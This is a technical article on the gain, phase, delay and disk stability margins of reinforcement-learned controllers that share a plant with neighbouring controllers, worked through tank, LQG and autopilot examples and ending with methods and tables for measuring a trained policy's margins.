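# Stability margins of learned controllers that share a system with other automatic controllers

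## Gain, phase and delay margins, and how a second controller uses them up

An automatic controller repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference, sometimes many times a second. Thermostats do this with temperature and cruise control with speed. Inverters, the power-electronic devices that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid, do it with voltage and frequency. Traditionally, an engineer wrote the rule that turns the measurement into the action, then checked the design's stability margins, which are the amounts by which the real system may differ from the engineer's model before it starts to oscillate out of control. In a learned controller, the rule is a trained neural network.

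Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Most plants have more than one controller. A power grid, for example, can have thousands of inverters, each reacting to voltages that the others change. A neighbouring controller is any other automatic controller, learned or not, that acts on the same plant or a connected one. It is hard to determine whether a learned controller keeps any stability margin once its neighbours react.

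### How a loop starts to oscillate

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes feedback as two or more systems that influence one another, which makes ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning circular. The standard way to avoid this circularity is to follow a signal once around the loop.

Suppose a controller reads the level of a water tank and sets a pump's flow in proportion to the error, adding water when the level is low and drawing it off when the level is high. The tank accumulates this flow, so it is an integrating plant. The pump responds to a change in level after half a second. We can test the loop by cutting it at one point, feeding in a steady sine wave, and measuring what comes back after one trip through the controller, pump and tank.

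The wave comes back with a different size, and the ratio of its returning size to its outgoing size is the loop gain. The loop gain depends on frequency because the tank has more time to fill during a slow wave than during a fast one. For this tank it is k/ω, where k is the controller's proportional gain and ω is the frequency in radians per second (one cycle per second is 2π, or about 6.28). The wave also comes back late. Engineers measure this lateness, called phase lag, in degrees, with 360° for a full cycle. The tank contributes 90° at every frequency, and the half-second delay adds 0.5ω radians.

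A correction that arrives too late can increase the error. If the trip round the loop takes half a cycle, the level has already swung to the other side when the correction lands, so the correction pushes it further out. If the loop gain is exactly 1 at the frequency where the lag is 180°, each swing produces another of the same size, and the oscillation continues with no input. If the gain there is above 1, each swing of the tank level is larger than the last, until a pump hits its limit or the tank overflows. Stability margins guard against this growing oscillation.

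The two frequencies that matter are therefore the gain crossover frequency (often just "the crossover frequency"), where the loop gain equals 1, and the phase crossover frequency, where the phase lag reaches 180°.

Picturing a wave that grows on each trip around the loop can suggest instability but cannot prove it. Åström and Murray give an example of a stable closed loop in which a wave at 2 radians per second comes back twelve times larger and exactly in step. The rigorous test is Nyquist's criterion, which plots the loop's response as a curve in the complex plane and counts how often the curve winds round the point −1. In Åström and Murray's example, cutting the gain by a factor between 4.5 and 12 makes the loop unstable. So a gain margin can have a lower limit as well as an upper one, and a neighbouring controller that weakens a loop can be as dangerous as one that strengthens it.

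### Gain margin, phase margin, delay margin

The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. It is measured at the phase crossover, the frequency where the total phase lag reaches 180°. For the tank with k = 1, the tank contributes 90° of lag and the delay contributes the other 90° at ω = π, or one cycle every two seconds. The loop gain there is 1/π, so the gain can rise by a factor of π, or about 3.14.

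The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop can take on before it becomes unstable. With k = 1, the loop gain equals 1 at ω = 1, where the lag is 90° plus half a radian (28.6°). The phase margin is therefore about 61°, the difference between this lag and 180°.

The delay margin is the extra time delay that the loop tolerates. A delay adds phase lag in proportion to frequency, so the delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency. For the tank it is 1.07 seconds. Loops with the same phase margin can have very different delay margins. Mirkin, in *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10*, compares two loops with a phase margin of 135° and crossover frequencies of 0.1 and 10 radians per second. The first tolerates 23.6 seconds of extra delay and the second tolerates 0.236 seconds.

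Raising the gain reduces the delay margin because it raises the crossover frequency and usually shrinks the phase margin too. In a worked exercise in the lecture notes *Delay and delay margin*, a tenfold increase in gain raises the crossover frequency from 0.5 to 5 radians per second and reduces the phase margin from 100° to 85°, so the delay margin falls from 3.49 seconds to about 0.3 seconds.

As a rule of thumb, Mirkin suggests a gain margin of 6 to 12 decibels (a factor of about 2 to 4) and a phase margin of 45° to 60°. Åström and Murray suggest a gain margin of 2 to 5 and a phase margin of 30° to 60°. The one-pump tank meets both recommendations.

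### When gain and phase change together

Each classical margin measures how much one quantity, such as gain or phase, can change while the other stays fixed, but in real systems both can change at once. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives an example of a loop with a gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1°. A gain increase of only 23%, combined with about 23° of extra phase lag, destabilizes it.

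A loop can have large gain and phase margins and still be close to instability. Åström and Murray construct one with a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70°, which would normally be considered ample. Its Nyquist curve nevertheless passes close to −1 at a frequency where neither margin is measured, and the system oscillates badly after every step change. The two margins measure the distance to −1 along only two paths, and the curve can come near the point between them.

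The disk margin closes the gap. Write the change in the loop as a complex number f that multiplies the loop's response: its magnitude is the change in gain, its angle is the change in phase, and f = 1 means no change. Seiler and colleagues consider every f of the form

f = (2 + (1 − σ)δ) / (2 − (1 + σ)δ), for all complex δ with |δ| < α.

These values fill a disk around f = 1. The number α sets its size. The skew σ sets whether the disk leans towards increases in gain or towards decreases. For a chosen skew, the disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable under every f in the disk. Setting δ to −α and +α gives the range of pure gain changes that the margin guarantees:

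from (2 − α(1 − σ)) / (2 + α(1 + σ)) to (2 + α(1 − σ)) / (2 − α(1 + σ)).

At zero skew the range is symmetric in ratio. It runs from 1/m to m, with m = (2 + α)/(2 − α). Some authors state the disk margin as the size α and others as the range, and turning the formula round converts the range back into the size:

α = 2(m − 1)/(m + 1).

A disk margin of 2/3 thus means that the gain may halve or double. When α is small, it is close to the fractional change in gain, so 0.1 means roughly 10% either way. The same disk also guarantees a phase margin φ with cos φ = 2m/(m² + 1), which is about 37° for m = 2. The margin is easy to compute from a linear model. At zero skew, α is the smallest value of 2|1 + L|/|1 − L| over all frequencies, where L is the loop's complex response.

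For the one-pump tank, α is 0.88, which gives a gain range from 1/2.58 to 2.58. The upper limit is below the classical gain margin of 3.14 because the range must also hold when the phase changes at the same time.

### Where a learned policy comes in

Seiler and colleagues remark that loops with good classical margins but a poor joint margin were seldom a problem when engineers shaped controllers by hand with graphs, since a controller with three or four adjustable numbers has little freedom to produce such a loop. Automated design over a rich class of controllers has that freedom, and neural networks are about as rich a class as there is.

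The learned controller, or policy, is a function from measurements to control actions. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm runs the policy through many episodes, usually in a simulator, where a flooded tank does no damage. After each step the algorithm receives a numerical reward, which for the tank might be the negative of the squared level error, minus a penalty for pump energy. It then adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This procedure doesn't account for stability margins unless the designer includes them, and training for reward alone can leave very small margins.

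The policy also observes only part of the system's state. It receives a level reading that is half a second old, and it can detect the water already in the pipe and the commands other controllers have just issued only through their later effect on the level.

A neural network also has no single gain, because the steepness of its response varies with the measurement it receives. One remedy is to linearize the network, replacing it with its slope at one operating point, and compute ordinary margins, which hold near that point. The other is to restate the margin so that it does not require linearity. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) does this by treating the disk as a set of plants, so that a controller satisfies the disk margin if it stabilizes every plant in the set. The set can then include nonlinear and time-varying changes, provided that the energy coming out of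 the uncertain part is at most α² times the energy going in.

### Four pumps on one tank

If a second pump on the tank has an identical controller that reads the same level through the same half-second delay, the two flows add, and the tank behaves as though one controller had twice the gain. With n such controllers the loop gain is n/ω, the gain margin is π/n, and the other margins follow from the formulas above.

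| Controllers | Gain margin | Phase margin | Delay margin | Disk margin α (gain range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 | 61° | 1.07 s | 0.88 (1/2.58 to 2.58) |
| 2 | 1.57 | 33° | 0.29 s | 0.37 (1/1.46 to 1.46) |
| 3 | 1.05 | 4° | 0.024 s | 0.04 (1/1.04 to 1.04) |
| 4 | unstable | – | – | – |

Each engineer tested one controller alone on the tank, correctly found a gain margin above 3 and a phase margin above 60°, and approved it. With three controllers running, the tank is still stable, but 24 milliseconds of extra delay would make it unstable, and a slightly slower sensor could add that much. Adding a fourth controller, which is as stable as the others on its own, starts an oscillation that doubles in size about every two seconds.

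The level's response to disturbances shows the system nearing instability as controllers are added. A disturbance halves in under half a second with one controller, but with three it oscillates at about one cycle every two seconds and takes more than ten seconds to halve. The average level stays on target throughout, so an operator who watches only slow averages would see nothing wrong before the fourth pump is added.

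Adding controllers also raises the crossover frequency, which increases with the total gain, from 1 radian per second to 3. Design models generally become less accurate as frequency rises. Seiler and colleagues show this with measurements from many hard disk drives, which agree with a simple model at low frequencies and scatter widely at higher ones. The smaller margin that remains therefore has to cover a larger modelling error.

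### The neighbours are part of the plant

The 1.05 in the table assumes that all three controllers change their gain together. If only one changes, it can raise its gain by a factor of 1.14, or add about 14° of lag or about 0.08 seconds of delay. The same software had margins of 3.14, 61° and 1.07 seconds when it controlled the tank alone. Its margins are smaller in service because it now controls a tank that two pumps are already regulating, and near 2.6 radians per second that combined system responds about three times as strongly as the bare tank.

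Opening one loop while all the others stay closed is a standard way to compute margins for systems with several inputs. Seiler and colleagues call this loop-at-a-time analysis and show where it fails. Their example is a simplified spinning satellite with two control channels and a controller of gain 1 on each. Opening either channel with the other closed gives an infinite gain margin, a phase margin of 90° and a disk margin of 2, the largest meaningful value for a disk with zero skew. But the satellite becomes unstable when one channel's gain is 0.9 and the other's is 1.1.

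The algebra is short enough to show why. If f₁ and f₂ are the two (positive) gain factors, the satellite is stable exactly when

f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) > 0.

While f₂ stays at 1, the second term is zero and f₁ may take any positive value. Once f₂ moves away from 1, the second term's weight of 100 means that a small change of f₁ in the opposite direction is enough to make the sum negative. The infinite margin of one channel therefore holds only while the other channel stays exactly at its design value. To account for this, engineers apply independent disks of perturbations to all channels at once and find the largest α that keeps the loop stable. For the satellite, this multi-loop disk margin is 0.0997, a gain range of about 10% either way.

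The tank can become unstable when all its controllers' gains rise, and the satellite when one gain rises while the other falls, so no direction of adjustment is safe for a controller in every system. Adding controllers does not always reduce the margin. Åström and Murray analyse many computers sending data through one router, each slowing down when the router drops its packets. In their model, the loop gain falls as senders join, because each sender reacts more weakly on a crowded link. A faster link raises the loop gain and can make the system unstable.

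In each example, the plant one controller acts on includes all the others, so its margin changes when they change. A neighbour can change because an operator retunes it, it drops out, or it is itself learning. A policy trained in a simulator encounters only the neighbours included in the simulation. If it learned to behave like the gain-1 controller on a simulated tank with one pump, it would pass every test there, but with the same weights it could be the fourth pump on a real tank, where the other three would reduce its margin.

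## Why training for reward alone does not secure a margin

The policy on the shared tank lost its margin because the other pumps changed the plant it acted on. But a policy can also finish training with almost no margin, even when it is the only controller on the plant and training finds the best possible policy. Control theorists found this in the 1970s in a family of problems simple enough to solve exactly.

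### When the controller measures everything

In these problems the plant is linear and the controller minimizes a quadratic cost, which is the long-run average of a weighted sum of squared deviations from target and squared control actions. For the tank, this cost is the reward from the previous section with its sign reversed. If the controller measures the plant's full state, meaning every quantity that affects what the plant does next, the controller with the lowest cost is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It multiplies each of these quantities by a fixed number and adds the results.

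The cost contains no term for stability margins, but in continuous time LQR has large ones anyway. Postlethwaite (2000), in a reply titled *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, gives the standard result that in each control channel the gain can rise without limit or fall by half, and the phase can shift by at least 60° either way. These margins exist because minimizing the cost keeps the loop's Nyquist curve at least a distance of 1 from the point −1 at every frequency. If the curve crosses the negative real axis, it must do so at −2 or beyond, so halving the gain brings the crossing no closer to the origin than −1, and raising the gain moves it further out. Where the loop gain is exactly 1, a distance of at least 1 from −1 means an angle of at least 60°.

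This guarantee doesn't cover delay. An aggressive LQR design that crosses over at 100 radians per second may tolerate only about 10 milliseconds of extra delay, even with its 60° of phase margin.

The guarantee also weakens when a computer runs the controller, because the computer measures and acts at intervals. Mao, Xu and colleagues note in *Maximal Gain and Phase Margins Attainable by PID Control* that the continuous-time result has no counterpart in discrete time, where LQR's gain and phase margins are generally limited. In a tank without the pump delay, a controller that removes a fraction K of the level error at each step leaves 1 − K times the old error, so the loop is stable only while K lies between 0 and 2. If the reward does not penalize pumping, the optimal choice is K = 1, and the loop loses stability once the gain doubles. Faster sampling reduces the fraction removed per step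 and so raises this limit, which fits Postlethwaite's remark that the margins approach the continuous-time ones as the sampling rate increases.

### When part of the state is hidden

A controller on a shared plant almost never measures the full state, because the state includes the values stored in the other controllers' software. The classical version of this problem is linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. It has the same linear plant and quadratic cost as LQR, but random disturbances act on the plant (process noise) and the controller receives only some measurements, with sensor noise added. The optimal controller uses a Kalman filter, which runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and corrects its estimate of the state with each new measurement. The controller then applies the LQR formula to the estimate as if it were the true state.

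An LQG regulator combines a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) with a Kalman filter. Each is optimal for its own problem, but for a while control theorists did not know whether the combination kept any of LQR's guaranteed stability margins. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed by counterexample that it does not.

Doyle's plant has two states, one control input and one measurement, and it is unstable without control. Let q be the weight on the state in the cost and W the strength of the process noise, with the control weight and the sensor noise both fixed at 1. The optimal controller gain g and filter gain h are

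g = 2 + √(4 + q) and h = 2 + √(4 + W).

Now multiply the control input by a factor m that the filter's model doesn't include. The closed loop can be stable only if 1 + (1 − m)gh > 0, which means

m < 1 + 1/(gh).

Both g and h are larger than 4, so no choice of q and W lets the gain rise by more than 1/16, or 6.25%. Larger values of q and W reduce this margin. With both at 1000, the gain can rise by a factor of at most 1.0009.

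On a Nyquist plot, the loop's response at zero frequency is −gh/(1 + gh), so the curve starts very close to −1 when gh is large. A small increase in gain moves the start of the curve past −1, and the plant then drifts away without oscillating.

The plant itself allows a good margin. Mao and colleagues prove that for plants of this kind a proportional-derivative controller, which reacts to the measurement and to its rate of change, can achieve an unlimited gain margin and a phase margin approaching 90°. On Doyle's plant, a derivative gain of 4 with any positive proportional gain tolerates every increase in gain and any cut of less than half. An ideal derivative would amplify sensor noise without limit, so a practical controller would filter it and lose some of this margin, but a good deal would remain. The LQG optimum gives up this available margin because its cost function does not depend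 on it.

### The same failure in reinforcement learning

LQG is a special case of reinforcement learning. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) set the reward to the negative of the LQG cost and had a learning algorithm search for a policy on a version of Doyle's plant sampled every 0.1 seconds, with q and W set to 1000. The algorithm had no model of the plant. The policy was a linear system with two state variables and four adjustable parameters, enough to represent the optimal controller exactly.

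In one version of the experiment, Venkataraman and Seiler used plain random search, drawing 100,000 sets of parameters from a box, evaluating the reward of each, and keeping the best. In another, they ran gradient ascent on the reward from 30,000 random starting points. They then used the plant model to compute the margins of the resulting controllers.

| Controller on Doyle's plant | Cost | Tolerated gain | Tolerated phase | Disk margin (as a gain factor) |
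|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | ±0.070° | 1.0007 |
| Random search | 148,900 | 0.9626 to 1.0059 | ±0.396° | 1.0058 |
| Gradient ascent | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | ±0.331° | 1.009 |

The policy from random search performs 8% worse than the optimal controller, and it becomes unstable if the plant responds 0.6% more strongly than it did in training. More training would reduce this margin on this plant, because with enough data the search converges to the optimal controller, which tolerates a rise of only 0.07%. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that such a policy could fail when it moves from a simulator to the real plant, or when a manufacturer trains it on one robot and installs it on others of the same model. A neighbouring controller can easily change the plant by more than either margin; on the tank, a second pump doubled the loop gain.

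Doyle's plant is an extreme case, but Venkataraman and Seiler found the same problem on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, which is stable without control. The aircraft has a slow rigid motion and a lightly damped vibration ten times faster. Here the policy had too few parameters to represent the optimal controller, and 100 runs of random search produced policies with costs between 0.0076 and 0.0087, against an optimum of 0.0072. Their disk margins, as gain factors, ranged from 1.012 to 1.396. Policies whose costs differed by no more than about 15% could therefore tolerate gain changes ranging from about 1% to 40%, and a designer could not have told from reward alone which policies had the larger margins.

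### Scaling the control input during training

Venkataraman and Seiler's remedy is to change the plant during training. For each run of data collection, the simulator draws a random number δ between −b and b and multiplies the policy's control action by 1 + δ. The policy doesn't observe δ. A policy that goes unstable at some of these gains gets a lower average reward, so the search moves towards policies that work across the whole range. If the plant has several inputs, each gets an independent draw, which matters for systems like the spinning satellite of the previous section.

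A wrong input gain is also a realistic fault. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (2021) lists actuator failures and changes in a robot's mass or inertia among the causes of this fault. A gain factor of 0.6 corresponds to a 40% loss of control effectiveness.

Venkataraman and Seiler repeated the random search 100 times at each of six levels of b, from 0 to 0.5. On Doyle's plant, both the disk margin and the cost rose with b. Their plots cover gain factors from 1 to 1.6 and costs up to 3.5 million, about 25 times the optimum. Even a factor of 1.6 is below the minimum of 2 in Mirkin's rule of thumb for gain margins, although a disk margin is a stricter measure. The trade-off was much milder on the flexible aircraft, where the plots cover gain factors up to 2.5 and costs up to 0.013, less than twice the optimum. The increase in cost needed to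 gain a margin therefore depends heavily on the plant, and the designer has to find it by trying several values of b.

Training with a random gain factor has limits that matter for shared plants. The factor is the same at every frequency, while the tank's other pumps strengthened its response mainly near 2.6 radians per second. The factor also changes only the gain, so the policy never encounters extra phase lag or delay in training, and any tolerance it gains for them is incidental. Training on random draws also doesn't guarantee stability at the gains between them. Some other methods replace the random draw with an opponent trained to find the worst disturbance. Others, such as the one in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, use semidefinite programming to project the policy after each training step onto controllers with a certified margin.

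On Doyle's plant, changing the reward to put less weight on the state improves the margin, but no weight lets the continuous-time version tolerate a gain increase of more than 6.25%. Venkataraman and Seiler add that in more complex problems it can be hard to work out which change to the reward would help. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) instead estimates gain and delay margins from experiments on the system and optimizes them directly alongside performance.

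### Why more noise makes it worse

Venkataraman and Seiler report that on Doyle's plant, the margins get smaller as the process noise in training grows. Adding process noise is the easiest way to make training conditions rougher, and it seems reasonable to expect a policy trained under rougher conditions to be more robust, but here the effect is the opposite.

This follows from Doyle's formulas. Stronger process noise raises W and therefore the filter gain h, which moves the limit 1 + 1/(gh) closer to 1. A filter designed for large disturbances gives each new measurement more weight when it updates its estimate, so the whole controller reacts more sharply.

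Training with process noise teaches a policy to reject outside disturbances, which is a different skill from tolerating a plant that responds more strongly than expected. The size of the noise does not depend on what the controller does. An error in the input gain, however, multiplies the controller's own action, so its effect feeds back around the loop and can grow with each pass.

The direction of the noise also matters. In Doyle's example, the noise pushes both states at once. Doyle suggested that designers might recover some robustness by adding fictitious noise when they design the filter. Loop transfer recovery, the method that grew out of this idea, usually adds the noise where the control action enters, and for well-behaved plants it can bring the margins back towards those of LQR. So a designer who adds noise to a simulator can't assume that it improves the margin without checking.

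### Does this hold for deep networks?

Venkataraman and Seiler used LQG problems, which are reinforcement learning problems, to prove by example that no algorithm that reliably finds the policy with the highest reward can guarantee a margin. The example provides little evidence of how often small margins occur in practice. The plants had two and four states, the policies were linear with four and six parameters, and the experiments computed each reward exactly from the model instead of estimating it from simulated episodes. A deep network trained on noisy estimates might stop far from the optimum, and on Doyle's plant the suboptimal policies had slightly larger margins than the optimal one.

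Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran the closest later test in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*. They trained controllers in simulation to balance a pole on a moving cart. Convolutional networks estimated the position of one visible point on the pole from camera images, and the researchers hid more and more of the pole from the top down. In theory, there is a minimum amount by which any controller must amplify sensor noise at its worst frequency, and this minimum rises as the visible point moves down. Both the reinforcement learning policies and a robust controller built from a fitted model performed worse and needed more data as more of the pole was hidden, and noisier sensing made the effect stronger.

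Their experiment measured performance, not margins, but the same theory gives limits on both. Mao and colleagues give formulas that convert this worst-case amplification into the largest margins any linear controller can have. For Xu and colleagues' cart-pole with the top 10% of the pole hidden, the highest tolerable gain is at most about 8 times the lowest, and the phase margin is at most just under 60°. With 30% hidden, the limits fall to about 3 times and 30°. On the half-hidden pole, no training method can recover the missing margin, so the engineer has to move the camera. Doyle's problem is different because the margin is achievable on his plant, but training for reward does not secure it.

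Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) show in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* that controllers for plants like Doyle's are also hard to learn from data. In their version of the plant, the input gain is unknown, and the gain margin measures how much error in this gain a controller tolerates. They prove a lower bound on how far a learned controller's cost must exceed the optimum. The bound holds for any algorithm that turns recorded data into a stabilizing linear controller, once there is enough data. As the control penalty and sensor noise shrink together, the sensitivity of the cost to errors in the gain grows as their value to the power −3/2, so making them 100 times smaller requires about 1,000 times as much data for the same accuracy. Feeding the policy a history of past measurements, a common remedy for hidden state, doesn't avoid the bound. The result covers only linear controllers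 and concerns cost, not margin.

No published study seems to have directly repeated Venkataraman and Seiler's experiment by training many deep policies with and without input scaling and comparing their margins. Nothing obvious prevents this. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) already determined the gain and phase margins of a neural-network autopilot numerically, by finding how much extra gain and how much extra delay the simulated loop could take.

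## Measuring the margins of a trained policy

An engineer can measure the margins of a trained policy without understanding its weights, because a margin is a property of the whole loop. The engineer decides how much margin the loop needs, computes its actual margin if a model of the plant exists, and then tests the running loop by disturbing it under the conditions the policy will meet in service.

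### How much margin to require

Flight control has written requirements for stability margins. In the United States, SAE's aerospace standard AS94900 includes a table of required gain and phase margins. It replaced *MIL-DTL-9490E* (2008), which covered the flight control systems of piloted aircraft. In Europe, ECSS (2010), a handbook on control performance in space systems, gives an example of a stability-margin requirement and guidelines for verifying one.

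Seiler and colleagues describe a gain margin of ±6 decibels and a phase margin of 45° as typical. A loop with that gain margin stays stable when its gain doubles or halves, which allows for an actuator that is stronger or weaker than its model. The phase margin allows for delay, such as the time an onboard computer takes to calculate each action. Both figures are conventions, and Seiler and colleagues warn that they are enough only while the loop works at frequencies where the design model is accurate.

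A loop with 45° of phase margin can still have a short delay margin if its crossover frequency is high. Sarhadi (2025), in *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design*, recommends testing the delay margin directly. Some textbooks require only that it exceed one sampling period, which is very short on a modern computer. Sarhadi suggests about 10% of the loop's rise time (the time the output takes to reach a new target).

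These figures do not include the effect of neighbouring controllers. Adding a second identical pump to the tank doubles the loop gain, which uses up a 6 dB margin. For four identical pumps to keep a combined margin of 6 dB, each would need a gain margin of 8, or 18 dB, when running alone. On a shared plant, it is simpler to require the 6 dB gain margin and 45° phase margin with the neighbours running.

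### Computing the margins from a model

If a model of the plant exists, the engineer first linearizes the policy at an operating point, such as a tank at its target level. Machine-learning software can calculate the slope of each action with respect to each measurement, and these slopes form a table of gains. If the policy also reads past measurements, each past step has its own table, and together the tables act as a linear filter. The engineer combines the gains or filter with the plant model to get the loop's response, then applies the formulas for the classical margins and the disk margin.

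Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network built only from these is exactly linear inside each of many small regions, and its slope jumps at the boundaries between them. Margins computed from the slope at one point can therefore be misleading. It is safer to compute them at many points around the operating point and report the smallest.

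Seiler and colleagues show how to use the model to compute the smallest combined change in gain and phase that destabilizes the loop, along with the frequency at which it does so. They then build a stable dynamic system that produces this change. The engineer can insert that system into a full nonlinear simulation to test the policy against the worst case found by the linear analysis. Plotting the margin against frequency can also reveal a small margin far from the crossover frequency, for example at a lightly damped vibration.

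### Raising the gain or the delay until the loop stops settling

Without a model, the engineer can multiply the policy's action by an adjustable factor, or delay it by an adjustable time, and watch how the system responds. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* applied this test to a neural autopilot on a simulated supersonic airframe. The network reads the angle of attack, Mach number and height, and sets four gains in a conventional autopilot, which commands the fins.

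The researchers placed a gain k in front of the actuator and raised it until the loop became unstable, which gave a gain margin of 20 log k decibels. They then replaced the gain with a delay and increased it until the loop became unstable at a delay of Δt. They measured the frequency f of the resulting oscillation, in cycles per second, and computed the phase margin as 360 × f × Δt degrees. This works because a delay changes the loop's phase but not its gain, so at the edge of stability the loop oscillates at the crossover frequency.

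On the one-pump tank, the gain test ends at k = 3.14. The delay test ends at 1.07 seconds, with the level oscillating at 0.159 cycles per second. The phase margin is therefore 360 × 0.159 × 1.07 = 61°, the same as in the model.

On real equipment, the engineer can estimate the gain limit without making the loop unstable. Disturbances die away more slowly as the gain rises, and their decay rate falls to zero at the limit. On the tank, a disturbance halves in 1.1 seconds at a gain of 2 and in 2.1 seconds at a gain of 2.5. A straight line through the two decay rates reaches zero at a gain of about 3.0, close to the true limit of 3.14.

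A margin test should lower the gain as well as raise it. The autopilot's airframe is unstable without control, so it can also diverge if the gain is too low, but the researchers looked only for the largest tolerable gain. They reported gain margins above 6 dB and phase margins above 45° at heights of 6, 8 and 10 kilometres, and similar results at other points. The training range extended to 14 kilometres.

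The change should grow in small steps from zero. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* instead used a binary search, which finds the largest tolerable delay among 16 candidates in about four tests. A binary search assumes that a larger change always brings the loop closer to instability. Åström and Murray's loop breaks this assumption. It is unstable when its gain is cut by a factor between 4.5 and 12, but stable again when the gain is cut further. A binary search that started with a twentyfold cut would find a stable loop and could miss the unstable range.

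The test should also check whether oscillations die away, since an unstable loop's oscillations can stay bounded. When four pumps share the tank, the oscillation grows only until the pumps reach full flow, then continues at a constant size. The level swings about 1.5 times as far from target as the error at which a pump reaches its limit. A test that checked only for overflow might wrongly pass this loop.

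### Choosing a controller by its measured margin

The same model-free study also used measured margins to choose the controller. Its plant was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright by swinging a horizontal arm beneath it. The controller had only four adjustable gains, so the experiment tests the method but provides little evidence about neural networks.

To measure a margin, the researchers scaled the motor voltage or delayed the measurements and ran the pendulum for five seconds. A run counted as stable if the arm stayed within 8° of its target, and the rod within 4°, throughout the last second. All five repeats had to pass. Bayesian optimization then fitted a statistical model to the results so far, predicted the reward and margin of controllers with untried gains, and chose the one with the largest expected improvement to test next. This produces a set of controllers in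 which a higher reward always comes with a smaller margin, and the engineer picks one.

The researchers trained five controllers with each method in simulation, then tested each controller five times on the real pendulum. The controllers trained for reward alone let the rod fall in 80% of runs. Those trained for reward and delay margin failed in 32%, and those trained for reward and lower gain margin (how far the gain can fall) never failed. With 2 grams added to the rod, the failure rates were 100%, 84% and 0%. The researchers suggest that training for the gain margin worked better because its estimates were less noisy.

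They also trained two controllers directly on the hardware, one for reward alone and one for both reward and lower gain margin, with 70 trials each. With 9 grams added, the reward-only controller failed every time and the one also trained for gain margin never did. With 5 grams added and extra noise, neither failed, and the reward-only controller scored slightly better.

### Channels, operating points and neighbours

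If a policy controls several channels, the engineer should inject the change into each one alone, to find which is fragile, and then into all of them together. The joint test catches failures like that of the spinning satellite, which has unlimited margin in each channel alone but can become unstable when both gains change. Two channels have four combinations of raised and lowered gain, but ten have 1,024. With that many, the worst case computed from the model is a better guide than trying every combination.

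The test also has to cover several operating points, because a network's slope varies between them. Sarhadi reports that experienced engineers use a gain increase of 6 dB or more as an acceptance test. They apply it at the operating points of a nonlinear system, and again in hardware-in-the-loop simulation, where the real control hardware runs against a simulated plant.

Large signals can expose problems that small ones do not. Sarhadi compared six controllers for steering an underwater vehicle. A simple proportional-derivative controller had one of the two best responses to a small step. The same controller became unstable in a second test, which used a 20° step, limited the rudder's angle and rate, and added disturbances and dynamics missing from the design model. Adding one parameter for anti-windup, which compensates when the actuator reaches its limit, kept the loop stable.

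Finally, the engineer should repeat the tests with the neighbouring controllers off, on and retuned. Suppose a policy that behaves like a gain of 1 shares the tank with one other pump. The tank is stable as long as the two gains add up to less than 3.14, so the policy's margin depends on its neighbour:

| Neighbouring pump | Policy's gain margin | Meets 6 dB? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 3.14 (9.9 dB) | yes |
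| On, gain 1 | 2.14 (6.6 dB) | yes |
| Retuned to gain 2 | 1.14 (1.1 dB) | no |

Here the policy passes the first two tests, but it would fail if the neighbour's operator doubled a setting. On other plants, the danger arises when the neighbour is off. For example, if a plant is unstable without control and needs a total gain of at least 1, two controllers with gains of 0.7 can stabilize it together, but neither can do so alone.

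### Four learned controllers and a linear one

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, compared the margins and other properties of four deep reinforcement learning algorithms and a linear controller. The algorithms were DDPG, which trains a network to choose a single action for each state; TD3, a more stable version of DDPG; PPO, which trains a network to output a probability distribution over actions; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the plant and plans with it. The linear controller was LQI, which is LQR with an integrator added to remove steady errors. All four algorithms had the negative of LQI's cost function as their reward, so differences in margin don't come from different goals.

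The plants were a chemical reactor whose output first moves the wrong way, two masses joined by a spring, and a nonlinear underwater vehicle. A harsher test on the vehicle added rudder limits, unmodelled dynamics, a disturbance and sensor noise. Each cell below gives the gain margin, then the delay margin in seconds.

| Controller | Reactor | Two masses | Underwater vehicle | Vehicle, harsher test |
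|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQI | 40.00; 1.70 | 21.15 dB; 0.17 | 25.30; 0.69 | unstable |
| DDPG | 2.14; 1.61 | 1.43 dB; 0.25 | 16.20; 0.35 | 2.80 dB; 0.16 |
| TD3 | 2.51; 1.58 | 2.85 dB; 0.52 | 15.85; 0.32 | 3.15 dB; 0.11 |
| PPO | 1.90; 0.90 | 1.95 dB; 0.35 | 16.45; 0.38 | 7.55 dB; 0.37 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.83; 0.70 | 2.45 dB; 0.48 | 13.32; 0.42 | 3.28 dB; 0.22 |

On the two masses, every learned controller has a gain margin far below 6 dB. The largest, TD3's 2.85 dB, allows the gain to rise by 39%, much less than an identical neighbour would add on a plant like the tank. The small margin did not show in the step response, where TD3 overshot its target by only 0.3% and LQI by 11.2%. TD3 has a smaller gain margin than LQI but tolerated three times as much delay.

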